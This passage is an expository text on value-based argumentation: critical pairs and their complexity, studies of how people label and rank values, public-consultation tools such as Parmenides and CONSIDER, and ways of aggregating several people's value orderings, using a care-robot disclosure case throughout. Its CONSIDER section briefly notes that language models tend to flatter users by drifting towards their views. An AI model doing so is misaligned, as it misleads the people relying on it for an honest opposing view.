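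The same method works for two people whose rankings are known, though it may not pick out a single preference as the cause. If the patient ranks P > H > A and another doctor ranks A > H > P, there are two shortest routes from one ranking to the other.

| Step | First route | Accepts *s*? | Second route | Accepts *s*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | P > H > A | Yes | P > H > A | Yes |
| 1 | H > P > A | No | P > A > H | Yes |
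| 2 | H > A > P | No | A > P > H | No |
| Doctor | A > H > P | No | A > H > P | No |

On the first route, *s* stops being accepted when health moves above privacy, and on the second, when autonomy moves above privacy. Both diagnoses are correct, because the patient must rank privacy above both health and autonomy to accept *s*, and the doctor ranks it below both. Persuading this doctor that privacy matters more than health would therefore not be enough to make the doctor accept *s*.

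Critical pairs also show where people with partly settled rankings have grounds for agreement (all of them could still accept the argument) and where they are at issue (only some could). Anyone sure that health ranks above privacy has ruled out a critical pair of *s*, so they are at issue over *s* with anyone who could still accept it. Since *t* has no critical pair, a person who has settled only one preference, whichever it is, can still accept *t*. Grounds for agreement don't guarantee agreement, though, because a patient who goes on to put privacy first will reject *t*.

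### Why critical pairs are hard to find in general

Checking a critical pair requires deciding both whether the argument is accepted under some ordering with v above w, a question in NP, and whether it is rejected under every ordering with w above v, a question in coNP.

D^p is the class of problems whose answer is "yes" exactly when the answers to an NP question and a coNP question are both "yes". Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced it in 1982. A standard example is deciding, for two given formulas, whether the first is satisfiable and the second is not. Every problem in NP or coNP is also in D^p, and computer scientists generally believe that the hardest problems in D^p are in neither.

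Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether a pair is critical is D^p-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. They start from the two-formula problem. Given formulas F1 and F2 and a new variable z, they form

> (not z or F1) and (z or F2)

The combined formula reduces to F1 if z is true and to F2 if z is false. It can therefore be satisfied with z true but not with z false exactly when F1 is satisfiable and F2 is not.

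The second step applies the 3-SAT construction to the combined formula. Ranking z's value pos above its value neg again corresponds to making z true, so "pos above neg" is critical for Φ exactly when the formula is satisfiable and z is true in every satisfying assignment.

For example, let F1 be "x" and F2 be "y and not y". The combined formula is "(not z or x) and (z or y) and (z or not y)". If z were false, y would have to be both true and false, so z must be true. The framework has 16 arguments and seven values, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways. Φ is accepted only under orderings that rank z's pos value above its neg value.

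Dunne and Bench-Capon conclude that the effort of identifying the points on which acceptance depends is "likely to be not well spent". That seems too pessimistic for the disputes they have in mind. With three values, six runs of EXTEND are enough to find every critical pair. When two people's rankings of k values are known, swapping adjacent values turns one ranking into the other in at most k(k − 1)/2 steps, so even with ten values, 46 runs are enough to find a preference on which their disagreement depends.

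### Agreement between people who rank values differently

People with different rankings can also agree for different reasons, as the two audiences in Hal's case do over *need*. In the running case, audiences that put health first and audiences that put autonomy first agree on *t*, but only the second group relies on *c*.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe two ways to reach agreement. One is to convert people to another ranking of values, and the other is to find further arguments that convince each audience by its own values. They illustrate the second with Margaret Thatcher's tax cuts for the highly paid in the 1980s. At Conservative Party conferences, where many people earned high salaries, it was enough to argue that people deserve to keep what they earn. For the country at large, the party argued that the benefits would trickle down to everyone. Bench-Capon and Atkinson take Thatcher's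 two re-elections as proof that this argument persuaded people, but the evidence is weak because voters had many other reasons to choose her.

### Disputes that only look like disputes about values

A disagreement can be attributed to the ranking only if the two people share everything else, as Bench-Capon assumes. In the table below, all four people rank A > P > H, but each has a different view of *c*.

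| View of *c* | Arguments accepted | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| As in the running case | {*c*, *t*} | Tell the doctor |
| *c* does not attack *s* | {*c*, *s*} | Keep silent |
| *c* rests on a forged form | {*d*, *s*} and the claim of forgery | Keep silent |
| *c* serves privacy, not autonomy | {*c*, *d*} | Keep silent |

Three of these people disagree with the first about what to do, but not about values. The second person is the easiest to misread, because {*c*, *s*} looks like the answer of someone who puts privacy first. The other two accept sets that fit no ordering of the values in the original framework, so an observer can tell that they have a different framework in mind.

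Disputes about attacks make it harder to test these models on people. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) criticises earlier experiments in which researchers drew up the framework themselves and compared participants' choices with it. The participants never saw the framework and had no chance to explain their choices, so a mismatch could mean that they had understood the dialogue differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people which attacks they recognise and evaluating each person's framework separately. In the running case, *c* is accepted and *d* is rejected under every ordering, regardless of the dispute over whether *c* attacks *s*.

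Searle assumes perfect information, which rules out disputes about facts, such as the third person's doubt about the form, but people in a hospital may not have perfect information.

The fourth person in the table disagrees about which value *c* serves. The disagreement is natural because consent to disclosure can be seen as exercising control over one's private information. If *c* serves privacy, it defeats *s* under every ordering. An audience that puts privacy first then wants the robot to tell the doctor, and one that puts autonomy first wants it to stay silent, because *c* can no longer defeat *d*. Changing this one label reverses the decision for the four orderings that put privacy or autonomy first.

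Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied how often people disagree about such labels in *Will Annotators Disagree?*. They used an existing collection of arguments on controversial topics, and give its size as 9,324 in one place and 5,270 in another. Annotators had given each argument one to five values from a list based on Schwartz's theory. The researchers selected the four annotators, out of 39, whose work overlapped most, and the eight most frequent values. For example, one argument held that a multi-party political system would bring fresh ideas to the forefront. One annotator might link it to universalism, because everyone gets equal opportunities, and another to achievement and personal security, because such a system solves problems better.

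They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the usual verbal scale, agreement was only fair for achievement, societal security and universal concern. It was moderate for power over resources, personal security and caring, and substantial for dependability.

These results come from four annotators, all from Western backgrounds, who spent less than three minutes on each argument on average. Homayounirad and colleagues concede that some of the disagreement may be noise. The annotators could also choose several values for an argument, while Bench-Capon's framework allows only one, so the figures do not measure how often people would disagree about an argument's main value. Still, a designer who labels the arguments without help would be unwise to treat every remaining disagreement as a difference in ranking.

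A program can help decide which labels to check. Homayounirad and colleagues trained language models to predict, for each value, whether annotators would disagree about its link to an argument. The best model had an average F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds.) Predicting each annotator's labels and then comparing them worked much worse, with a best score of 0.36.

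### Whether people judge arguments this way

Bodanza and Freidin (2023) tested the framework itself on people in four experiments, which they report in *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*. The first used 64 undergraduates in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, none with a background in logic or argumentation theory. They read a version of Hal's case with a woman called Martina in his place. There were four arguments:

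- *A*: Martina may take the insulin because her life depends on it.
- *B*: She may not, because it infringes Carla's property.
- *C*: She may if she replaces it afterwards.
- *D*: She may take it without replacing it, since she could do so to save her life even if she were too poor to pay.

The students said which values each argument promoted, which value mattered more, which arguments were incompatible, which defeated which, and which won the debate.

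Across the experiments, people's acceptance of arguments followed how important they considered the values promoted, independently of the attacks and defeats they perceived. They often thought that one argument promoted several values to different degrees. They tended to accept only the arguments that promoted the values they favoured, and few accepted an argument regardless of how they ranked the values, as objective acceptance would require.

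The two ways of judging give different predictions if *D* attacks *C*, *C* attacks *B* and *B* attacks *A*, as in Bench-Capon's version of the case.

| Value ranked first | Accepted in the framework | Arguments that promote this value |
|---|---|---|
| Life | *A*, *B*, *D* | *A*, *D* |
| Property | *A*, *C*, *D* | *B*, *C* |

The first row is a weaker test than it looks. Students who put life first might agree that Carla's property rights are real but outweighed, and would then hardly say that *B* "wins". The effective arguments, which are the ones to act on, are *A* and *D* in this case, the two that promote life. The second row is a better test because its effective arguments are *A* and *C*. The comparison would be clearer if people were asked separately which arguments they acknowledge and which they would act on.

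People often reason badly, so Bodanza and Freidin do not claim to have refuted the framework as a standard of good reasoning. But anyone who uses it to explain why two real people disagree makes a claim about how those people think. If those people accept arguments because they like the values and ignore attacks, their answers may fit no ordering of values, or may fit one that played no part in their judgment.

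Studies of argumentation without values give mixed results. Bodanza and Freidin describe work by Rosenfeld and Kraus, who found that many people accept arguments that conflict. Some may have wanted to seem impartial. Others may have refused to let an argument with a weaker value defeat one with a stronger value, as Bench-Capon's audiences do. *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (2019) describes a test with twelve sets of arguments in ordinary language. Among the rules compared, the best predictors of people's judgments were CF2, a variant of Dung's approach, and grounded semantics, which accepts the same arguments as EXTEND. Neither result shows that people apply the defeat rule for values, but both suggest that attacks influence people's judgments in some settings.

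### New arguments can end unanimity

An argument's class depends on which other arguments people have put forward. In Bench-Capon's 2003 version of Hal's case, people accept the argument that Hal may take the insulin whether they rank life or property higher, until someone objects that he is endangering Carla's life. The only reply then available is compensation, which answers the objection only if property ranks above life. As a result, only people who rank property above life still accept the argument for taking the insulin, even though that argument appeals to life.

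*Disagree and Commit* (2025) treats agreement as a matter of degree and studies how it changes as people add arguments. The paper uses a principle called weak cautious monotony to limit the change under certain constraints. If the old attacks stay the same and no new argument attacks anything an audience with a total ordering accepts, that audience keeps everything it has accepted, because its accepted arguments still defeat everything they defeated before and have no new attackers.

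In the running case, *c* is objectively accepted only because nothing attacks it. Suppose the patient objects that nobody mentioned a robot at admission, so the agreement does not cover what a robot observes in private. If this objection serves privacy and attacks *c*, every audience that ranks privacy above autonomy will reject *c* unless someone answers the objection. The earlier result was still correct for the arguments then available, but a hospital that reports that *c* is accepted under every ordering should also state which arguments it considered.

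### Unanimity, truth and relativism

Even with a fixed list of arguments, unanimity does not establish truth. If everyone wrongly believes that the admission form is genuine, they will all mistakenly accept *c*, however they order their values.

Objective acceptance is still useful to a moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Suppose one ranking of health, privacy and autonomy is correct but nobody knows which. If the arguments, attacks and labels are right, *c* is accepted under the correct ranking, because it is accepted under every ranking. The realist can rely on *c* without settling which value matters most. This reasoning fails if the correct view leaves some values incomparable, since objective acceptance covers only total orderings.

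When different value orderings lead to different conclusions, a realist can say that the patient and the doctor are both rational and that at least one of them is wrong. Searle's claim concerns what it is rational to value, so it does not imply that both are right. Both may be wrong if the best course is one nobody has proposed, such as helping the patient tell the doctor themselves.

A relativist, who holds that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a person or a culture, can say that *s* is right for the patient and *t* for the doctor. The relativist can still say that a patient who accepts *d* along with *s* is wrong by their own standards, because no ranking supports *d*. The relativist and the realist can therefore agree on every extension in the six-ordering table. They disagree about whether one of those orderings is correct, and the framework provides no evidence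 about that.

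## Locating value disagreement in public consultations

Governments that consult the public on a policy often learn how many people object, but not whether they dispute the facts, the policy's effects or the values behind it. For example, a petition to repeal Britain's ban on fox hunting had 43,867 signatures when it closed in November 2007. Its claims included that the ban ignored an official inquiry, threatened livelihoods and persecuted a minority. People could sign because of any one of these, but the government would send every signatory the same reply. Cartwright and Atkinson, in *Political Engagement Through Tools for Argumentation*, use this petition to show why a consultation should ask people which part of a justification they reject.

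They extended Parmenides, a website built for this purpose, which Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney presented in *PARMENIDES* (2006). Its first debate was about the case for invading Iraq in 2003. A later debate about installing more speed cameras on British roads is a simpler example.

### The argument scheme and its critical questions

Parmenides presents every policy as an instance of the same argument scheme, which is a standard pattern of reasoning:

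> In circumstances R, we should perform action A. This will lead to circumstances S, which achieve goal G and so promote value V.

One argument in the speed-camera debate is that too many people die on the roads (R), so the government should install cameras (A). Drivers would then slow down (S) and fewer people would die (G), which promotes the value of life (V). The website leaves out S because users might confuse it with the goal. *Supporting Argument in E-Democracy* (Cartwright, Atkinson and Bench-Capon) gives two more justifications for cameras: they promote law and order by deterring speeding, and they increase government wealth through fines. Each justification is a separate argument with its own value, so the scheme supplies the value labels that a value-based argumentation framework takes as given.

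An argument that fits a scheme stands until someone raises a "critical question" that its proponent cannot answer. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 such questions for this scheme, in three groups.

| What the questions are about | Number | Examples for speed cameras |
|---|---|---|
| How to formulate the problem | 8 | Can cameras have the claimed effects? Is government wealth a value worth promoting? |
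| What is true now and what others will do | 2 | Are road deaths too high? Will drivers slow down? |
| Which action to choose | 7 | Would educating drivers also save lives? Would cameras reduce privacy? |

Only the questions in the third group depend on how people rank values. For example, someone who values both life and privacy but puts privacy first raises a question from this group. Someone who says government wealth is not worth promoting at all raises a question from the first group, because they have a different list of values.

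### What a participant sees

Atkinson and her co-authors first wrote a program that let users choose their own attacks on a policy. They had identified 15 kinds of attack with 34 variants, and casual users found choosing the right one almost as hard as putting the objection into words. Parmenides instead leads everyone through the same screens, mostly with statements to agree or disagree with, so nobody needs to know the theory:

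1. The user reads the justification, with links to the reasons for each part, and either accepts it and leaves or goes on to challenge it.
2. The user says which of the values are worth promoting. Anyone who rejects all of them goes straight to the exit, since there is too little common ground for a debate.
3. The user says whether the policy's goals would promote those values, and can add consequences that would harm them.
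4. The user says whether the policy would have the claimed consequences. A "not applicable" option is there for people who reject what the question presupposes.
5. The user can suggest other actions that would have the same consequences.
6. The user says whether the description of the current situation is correct.

Users see a summary of their answers and can then propose their own policy by entering the circumstances, an action, its consequences and the reasons for wanting those consequences.

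In the speed-camera debate, users can also question the evidence. Users who doubt that cameras reduce speeding see the city council's claim that road deaths fell from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent after it installed cameras. (The example does not say what these are percentages of.) This evidence concerns deaths rather than speeding, and users can point this out because the last question about any piece of evidence is whether it justifies the statement.

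The six screens can miss disagreement about how values should be ranked. Suppose a hospital used them to consult patients on whether the care robot should tell the doctor about missed doses. A patient who ranks privacy above health could agree that the doses were missed, that the doctor would act, that this would promote health and that health is worth promoting. They would have nothing to object to on any screen but would still want the robot to keep silent.

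This is because the screens omit the objection that a policy harms some other value. Atkinson and colleagues leave that objection to an optional stage where users propose their own policy. They say a well-formed position justifies the action if nobody can raise any of the objections on the screens. For this patient, however, the answers show only that *t* is worth acknowledging, not that the robot should act on it.

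### From answers to a framework

Parmenides stores the answers in a database, and a separate program turns them into argumentation frameworks, one for each value in the government's case. Each framework has the argument for that value in the centre, surrounded by the statements the argument relies on and the opposite of each. Each statement and its opposite attack each other, and the opposite also attacks the central argument. If more users agree with the opposite than with the statement, the opposite defeats both the statement and the central argument.

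Cartwright and Atkinson show this with a small set of answers about fox hunting. Two users agreed that repealing the ban would create rural jobs and eight disagreed, so the argument from prosperity fails. The program also averages agreement by type of statement, which shows whether people mainly dispute the circumstances, the goals or the values. In the Iraq debate, the answers could separate people who thought Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction from those who thought he would disarm without an invasion.

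Counting support for each statement separately can hide widespread opposition to an argument. Suppose 30 per cent of users doubt only that many drivers break the speed limit, another 30 per cent doubt only that cameras would stop them, and a further 30 per cent doubt only that law and order is worth promoting. Then 90 per cent reject the argument from law and order, but each statement has 70 per cent support, so the program treats the argument as justified. To avoid this, the program could also count how many users accept every statement in the argument.

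A second program analyses the policies that users propose and does use value-based argumentation frameworks. It makes one argument for each value that users want to promote, and each argument attacks the value behind the government's policy. An administrator then ranks the values, though Cartwright and Atkinson suggest that users could vote on the ranking instead, and the program lists the actions that survive. But nothing attacks the users' values within a framework, so the ranking determines only whether the government's value survives. In *Computational Support for Public Debate and Policy Justification*, Atkinson instead feeds the answers to software agents that reason about policies according to their own values.

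### The consultation tools of the IMPACT project

IMPACT, a European research project that ran from 2010 to 2012, developed Parmenides into two further tools. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Wyner describe both in *Using Argumentation to Structure E-Participation in Policy Making*. The Structured Consultation Tool presents a policy for criticism, as Parmenides does. In the Critique Tool, a member of the public proposes a policy and the program raises objections.

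Both tools generate their arguments from a model of what could happen. The model for speed cameras gives the outcome of each combination of actions, together with the values it promotes or demotes. Freedom here means civil liberties, mainly privacy, and compliance means obedience to the law.

| Government | Drivers | Road deaths | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Keep speeding | Stay high | – | – |
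| Installs cameras | Keep speeding | Stay high | Budget (through fines) | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | Stay high | Compliance | Freedom |
| Installs cameras | Slow down | Fall | Life, compliance | Freedom |
| Educates drivers | Slow down | Fall | Life, compliance | Budget |
| Educates drivers | Keep speeding | Fall | Life | Budget |

People who expect drivers to ignore the cameras disagree with the government about which row of the table will happen. Those who think education cannot help drivers who keep speeding disagree about causes, and would delete the last row. People who accept the whole table can still disagree about what to do because they rank life, freedom and the budget differently.

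Atkinson and Bench-Capon build a value-based argumentation framework from this model and evaluate it under different assumptions. They first settle whether drivers will slow down, then rank the values. The table below assumes that fewer people die if drivers slow down.

| Will cameras slow drivers down? | Ranking | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Budget > life > freedom > compliance | Install cameras to save lives |
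| No | Budget > life > freedom > compliance | Install cameras to raise money |
| Yes | Budget > freedom > life > compliance | Nothing |
| Yes | Freedom > life > budget > compliance | Educate drivers |

In the first two rows, the factual dispute changes the reason for installing cameras but not the decision. The last row corrects a slip in the survey, which says that the government should educate drivers if the ranking is freedom > budget > life > compliance. Because that ranking puts budget above life, the objection that education costs too much would defeat the argument for education.

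The Structured Consultation Tool uses questions from the same model as Parmenides, but in a different order. Users first answer questions about the facts, then about whether the goals promote the values, whether the policy would have the claimed effects and whether some other action would be better. Users who disagree with a factual or causal claim see an argument from a credible source, such as accident statistics, and can challenge that too. On the last screen, users say which values they endorse, whether any are missing and how they rank them, so a patient who puts privacy above health can say so directly.

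Bench-Capon and colleagues regard challenges on the last screen as subjective and the earlier ones as objective, but an earlier question in their own example also depends on values. The model treats it as a matter of fact whether cameras are an "unacceptable" intrusion on privacy. Some people may find the intrusion acceptable only because it saves lives. They would be ranking life above privacy, but the tool would record a disagreement about what cameras do. A designer could avoid this by first asking whether cameras reveal people's movements, then asking on the last screen how much that matters.

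There is little evidence on how well any of these tools work. Atkinson and colleagues (2006) say they are satisfied that Parmenides is usable, but give no trial results. Cartwright and Atkinson say only that they plan large field tests. Bench-Capon and colleagues mention small-scale evaluations of the Structured Consultation Tool and the earlier version that Cartwright (2011) developed in his doctoral thesis, *Digital decision-making*. Users liked the aims and found the tool easy to learn, but wanted to make their own proposals, which led to the Critique Tool. Bench-Capon and colleagues don't give the number of participants or report a controlled comparison with a petition or discussion board, and they say both tools still need testing on a live policy issue.

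### CONSIDER and other tools that use language models

Language models make it possible to ask people for their reasons in their own words. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford for divisive topics such as abortion, immigration and war. One person talks to the program, which uses several copies of the language model Llama-3 for separate tasks:

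1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. The model asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct.
3. A second model writes a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values, specific claims and commitments that the opponent will not give up.
4. A third model argues with the user from that profile. Its instructions tell it to find out where the two sides differ and to distinguish disputes over whether one thing causes another from conflicts over which moral commitment comes first.
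5. Other models analyse the conversation. They list points of agreement, disagreement and possible agreement, assess how far the user acknowledged uncertainty, and rate how strongly considerations such as autonomy, harm and fairness featured.

The program writes the profile before the argument starts because language models tend to give answers that please their users. An opponent that made up its position during the conversation might drift towards the user's view or simply reverse the user's claims.

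CONSIDER is not meant to settle the value conflicts it finds. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues follow John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view deserves attention because it may be right or partly right, and because answering it helps people understand their own view. The program therefore succeeds if users better understand what they value and where others differ, even if nobody changes their mind.

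It is not known whether CONSIDER achieves this. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and discussed it at a seminar, which produced a list of risks but did not measure its effect on users. The risks include users treating the conversation as a contest, hardening their views, adopting the program's wording for their own beliefs, and avoiding arguments with real people. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues say the next step is to run controlled experiments and longer studies.

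CONSIDER is also better at identifying factual disputes than resolving them. It cannot search for evidence, so it is instructed to explore a user's factual claims without necessarily disputing them. The Structured Consultation Tool can at least show the user a source. An opponent with fixed commitments may also misrepresent a disagreement about how to rank values. For example, the doctor who wants the robot to speak cares about privacy but puts health first, and might change their mind if the missed doses were harmless.

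Hohnen-Ford and colleagues contrast CONSIDER with other uses of language models. Some chatbots are meant to move people towards the middle of an opinion scale, but such a shift may mean that someone has reconsidered, or only that they are tired or deferring to the chatbot. The Habermas Machine is meant to find a statement that the members of a group can endorse together.

| Tool | What it does about a value conflict |
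|---|---|
| Parmenides | Records it, and ends the debate if the user shares none of the policy's values |
| Structured Consultation Tool | Records the user's ranking for the government to compare with its own |
| Critique Tool | Points out values that the user's proposal would demote or neglect |
| CONSIDER | Argues the other side, then summarises where the two sides differ |
| Depolarising chatbots | Try to make the user's position less extreme |
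| Habermas Machine | Drafts and revises a group statement while preserving minority criticisms |

The first two suit a government that wants to know why people object. If most objectors doubt that cameras reduce deaths, the government can publish better evidence or look for another policy. If they accept the evidence but put freedom first, more accident statistics will not persuade them.

### Reasons and people that the tools miss

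Fixed questions make answers easy to count but can miss the reason that matters most to someone. A patient who opposes disclosure because they distrust this particular doctor would find no screen where they could say so. Cartwright and Atkinson accept this limitation because free text would be hard to compare and open to abuse. In their version, users build their own proposals from drop-down menus, with a little room for other comments. An administrator may add a point to the debate if enough people raise it, so a rare but good objection could still go unnoticed.

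Parmenides also puts almost no questions to people who support a policy, since they exit as soon as they accept the justification. A driver who wants cameras only for the revenue therefore gives the same answer as one who wants them to save lives. Cartwright and Atkinson found this fault in petitions. Asking supporters the same questions as opponents would fix it.

CONSIDER avoids fixed questions, but this leaves the language model to decide which disagreements are about facts and which are about values. If a patient says that telling the doctor "would do no good", they may mean that treatment would fail or that good health gained this way isn't worth having. Users can correct the early summary of their position, but the published design doesn't let them correct the final analysis. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that language models may also draw their opposing views from a narrow range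 of moral outlooks. A government that wanted to add up the results would need to check how disagreements were classified and ask participants a common set of questions.

None of these tools makes its users representative of the public. People choose whether to visit a consultation website, and those with strong feelings are probably more likely to visit. Parmenides lets users give details such as education and marital status, which could help show who is missing. But giving them is optional, and the version Cartwright and Atkinson describe has no means of analysing the data. If 87 per cent of respondents agree that cameras would save lives, the percentage among the public may differ. A government that wants to know what the public thinks should put the same questions to a random sample.

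Whoever sets up the debate chooses the values. The case for repealing the hunting ban, for instance, includes the claim that withdrawing support from animal rights extremists promotes "tolerance". Users can reject this link, but they cannot assign the argument a different value and see the result. Some apparent conflicts over values may therefore come from the labels, as the annotators' disagreements in the previous section suggest.

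In the Critique Tool, the government also decides which circumstances are relevant. Bench-Capon and colleagues admit that this can be seen as a weakness, but reply that a proposal must appeal to its audience, which here is the government. That makes sense for someone trying to persuade a minister, but it is a poor defence in a consultation, where the government is supposed to find out what it has overlooked.

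## Combining the judgments of several audiences

After a consultation, a group may know that its members rank values differently but still have no decision. Suppose the hospital wants one answer for its care robot and asks three people who agree on the arguments, the attacks and the value labels. The hospital can combine their value orderings, the defeats each person recognises, or the sets of arguments each person accepts.

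| Person | Ordering | Defeats | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | P > A > H | *s* on *t*, *c* on *d*, *d* on *t* | {*c*, *s*} |
| Doctor | H > P > A | *t* on *s*, *c* on *d* | {*c*, *t*} |
| Ethicist | A > H > P | *t* on *s*, *c* on *s*, *c* on *d*, *d* on *t* | {*c*, *t*} |

### A majority cycle

Taking a majority vote on each pair of values gives no collective ordering here, because the majorities form a cycle. The patient and the doctor prefer privacy to autonomy, the patient and the ethicist prefer autonomy to health, and the doctor and the ethicist prefer health to privacy.

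The Borda and Kemeny rules do not produce a single ordering either. The Borda rule gives a value one point for each value ranked below it in each person's ordering, and all three values score three points. The Kemeny rule picks the ordering with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the people's own orderings, and those three tie. The decision then depends on how the hospital breaks the tie, because the patient's ordering leads to silence and the other two lead to telling the doctor.

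A majority vote on defeats does give an answer. At least two people recognise that *t* defeats *s*, *c* defeats *d* and *d* defeats *t*. With only these three defeats, *c* defends *t* against *d*, and *t* defeats *s*, so the group accepts {*c*, *t*}.

But no ordering of the values produces all three defeats behind the hospital's decision. The attack of *s* on *t* fails only if health ranks above privacy, and the attack of *c* on *s* fails only if privacy ranks above autonomy. Health then ranks above autonomy, so the attack of *d* on *t* should fail too, yet the majority kept it. Leaving some values unranked doesn't help, since preferences must still be transitive.

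Voting on the arguments themselves also gives {*c*, *t*}. All three people accept *c*, two accept *t*, one accepts *s* and nobody accepts *d*.

### When the methods disagree

Suppose the ethicist ranks A > P > H instead. The ethicist still accepts {*c*, *t*}, but majorities now prefer privacy to autonomy, privacy to health and autonomy to health. The collective ordering is therefore P > A > H, under which the robot keeps silent. Voting on arguments still gives {*c*, *t*}, by two votes to one, so the robot tells the doctor.

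A group can decide which attacks succeed as defeats by voting on each attack, or by first combining its members' value rankings into a collective ordering by majority. When two arguments promote different values, a vote on an attack between them is a vote on how those values rank. With an odd number of people and no majority cycle, the two methods therefore always give the same defeats.

The doctor and the ethicist both want the robot to speak, but for different reasons. The doctor thinks health matters more than privacy, while the ethicist thinks the patient's agreement matters more than privacy. A majority rejects each ranking, even though a majority wants the robot to speak. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* compares its own problem to this "discursive dilemma", known from the study of group judgments. The hospital should combine everyone's value rankings if it owes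 the patient a reason that the group endorses. If it only needs a decision, it is hard to justify overruling two people out of three because their reasons differ.

The paper's main example contains the same conflict. Three experts consider a ban on diesel cars, which promotes environmental responsibility. One objection is that artisans cannot afford new vehicles, and another is that electric cars need too many charging stations. The city could pay for subsidies and stations, but a counterargument is that it cannot afford to spend more.

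| Expert | Ranking | Accepts the ban? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Economy > infrastructure > fairness > environment | No |
| 2 | Economy > environment > fairness > infrastructure | Yes |
| 3 | Fairness > environment > economy > infrastructure | Yes |

The Borda scores are 7 for the economy, 5 for fairness, 4 for the environment and 2 for infrastructure. Under the resulting ordering, the argument that the city cannot afford subsidies prevails, so the objection about artisans stands and defeats the ban. Majority voting on defeats gives the same result. Yet two of the three experts accept the ban. The second thinks the environment outweighs both objections, and the third thinks the city should find the money to answer them.

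Combining orderings can make a group accept an argument that every member rejects. Suppose *s* promotes privacy, and three unattacked arguments attack it, one each for health, autonomy and cost. Three people rank privacy second, and each ranks a different one of the other values first. Each person rejects *s* because the attack based on their top value succeeds. But privacy beats each of the other values by two votes to one, so it comes first in the collective ordering. All three attacks then fail, and the group accepts *s*.

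Voting on arguments and voting on defeats can also fail in opposite directions. For example, under the original three rankings, a privacy argument might attack an autonomy argument, which attacks a health argument, which attacks the privacy argument. Each person accepts two of the three arguments, and each argument has two supporters, so a vote on arguments accepts all three. A vote on defeats keeps all three attacks, which form a cycle that no individual's defeats contain, so it accepts none of the arguments.

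### Collective defeats that no ordering explains

*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* examines which voting methods avoid this problem. A method preserves the property of being a "defeat graph" if the collective defeats fit some total ordering whenever each person's defeats fit one. The paper first covers quota rules, which keep an attack when at least a fixed share of people recognise it as a defeat. In the running case, with the original rankings, no quota preserves this property.

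| Supporters required | Defeats kept | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | All five | {*c*, *t*} |
| 2 of 3 | *t* on *s*, *c* on *d*, *d* on *t* | {*c*, *t*} |
| 3 of 3 | *c* on *d* | {*c*, *s*, *t*} |

The lowest quota keeps the attacks between *t* and *s* in both directions, and the highest quota drops both attacks. No total ordering of the values can keep both or drop both. The highest quota also leaves the robot with undefeated arguments both for telling the doctor and for keeping silent.

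The general proof uses a long cycle of attacks between arguments that each have their own value. There are as many people as attacks, and each person recognises only one attack, different from everyone else's. Each person's view fits an ordering of the values, because the attacks that fail for that person form a chain and not a full cycle. If the cycle is long enough, one supporter per attack is too few to meet the quota, so the group rejects every attack in the cycle, which no ordering can do.

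This result rules out more than it may seem to. Endriss and Grandi had shown that quota rules are the only rules with three properties:

- Anonymity: it does not matter which person holds which view.
- Monotonicity: extra support for an attack never causes the group to drop it.
- Independence: whether the group keeps an attack depends only on who recognises that attack.

Any rule that always gives explainable defeats must therefore lack at least one of them.

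A second proof uses Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that if there are at least three options, every rule for combining orderings that is independent and respects unanimous preferences is a dictatorship, meaning that it always copies the same person's ordering. If there are three values with one argument each, and every argument attacks the other two, then each person's defeats determine their whole ordering. A rule that combines these defeats and preserves explainability is therefore also a rule for combining orderings, so by Arrow's theorem it must be a dictatorship, violate independence or drop a defeat that everyone recognises.

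Independence seems the right property to give up, because shared values link the attacks. A group cannot sensibly decide whether *c* defeats *s* without considering what it has decided about *t* and *d*. Respect for unanimity is also a weaker requirement than it sounds, because it applies to individual preferences or defeats. In the case where everyone rejects *s*, majority voting does not override any unanimous preference.

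Some rules that violate independence give explainable results. One adopts the defeats of the most representative person. *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, 2018) describes another, which chooses the defeats that fit some ordering and differ from the individuals' defeats on the fewest attacks in total. In the running case, the doctor's and the ethicist's orderings tie with five differences each, and the patient's has six. The tie doesn't affect whether *t* is accepted, because *t* is accepted under both orderings.

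The three orderings tied under the Kemeny rule, but the patient's now loses. Because *t* and *s* attack each other, a disagreement about health and privacy counts as two differences, while one about autonomy and either of the other values counts as one. This is a reason to be wary of the new rule, since the weight it gives a comparison between values depends on how many attacks involve that comparison, and anyone can change that number by adding arguments.

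### Working back to the orderings

If the hospital combines people's value orderings, an ordering can always explain the resulting defeats. But people may be willing to say which attacks they think succeed without revealing how they rank the values. The hospital can then infer an ordering for each person from their answers and combine the inferred orderings. This inference is similar to recovering one person's ordering from the arguments they accept.

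This can make the decision depend on a preference that nobody expressed. In the diesel example, no argument about fairness attacks one about infrastructure, or vice versa. Swapping these two values at the bottom of the second expert's ranking therefore leaves that expert's defeats unchanged, but it takes a Borda point from fairness, which then ties with the environment on 4. If the tie is broken in favour of the environment, the group accepts the ban it had rejected.

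*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* proves that a rule for combining orderings avoids this dependence in every framework only if it is independent. By Arrow's theorem, when there are three or more values, such a rule is a dictatorship or overrides unanimous preferences. The problem disappears in frameworks with at most two values. It also disappears when every pair of values has at least one attack between them, because the defeats a person recognises then fit only one total ordering. This holds in the running case, where the defeats the doctor recognises leave one possible ordering, while the doctor's acceptance of {*c*, *t*} leaves four.

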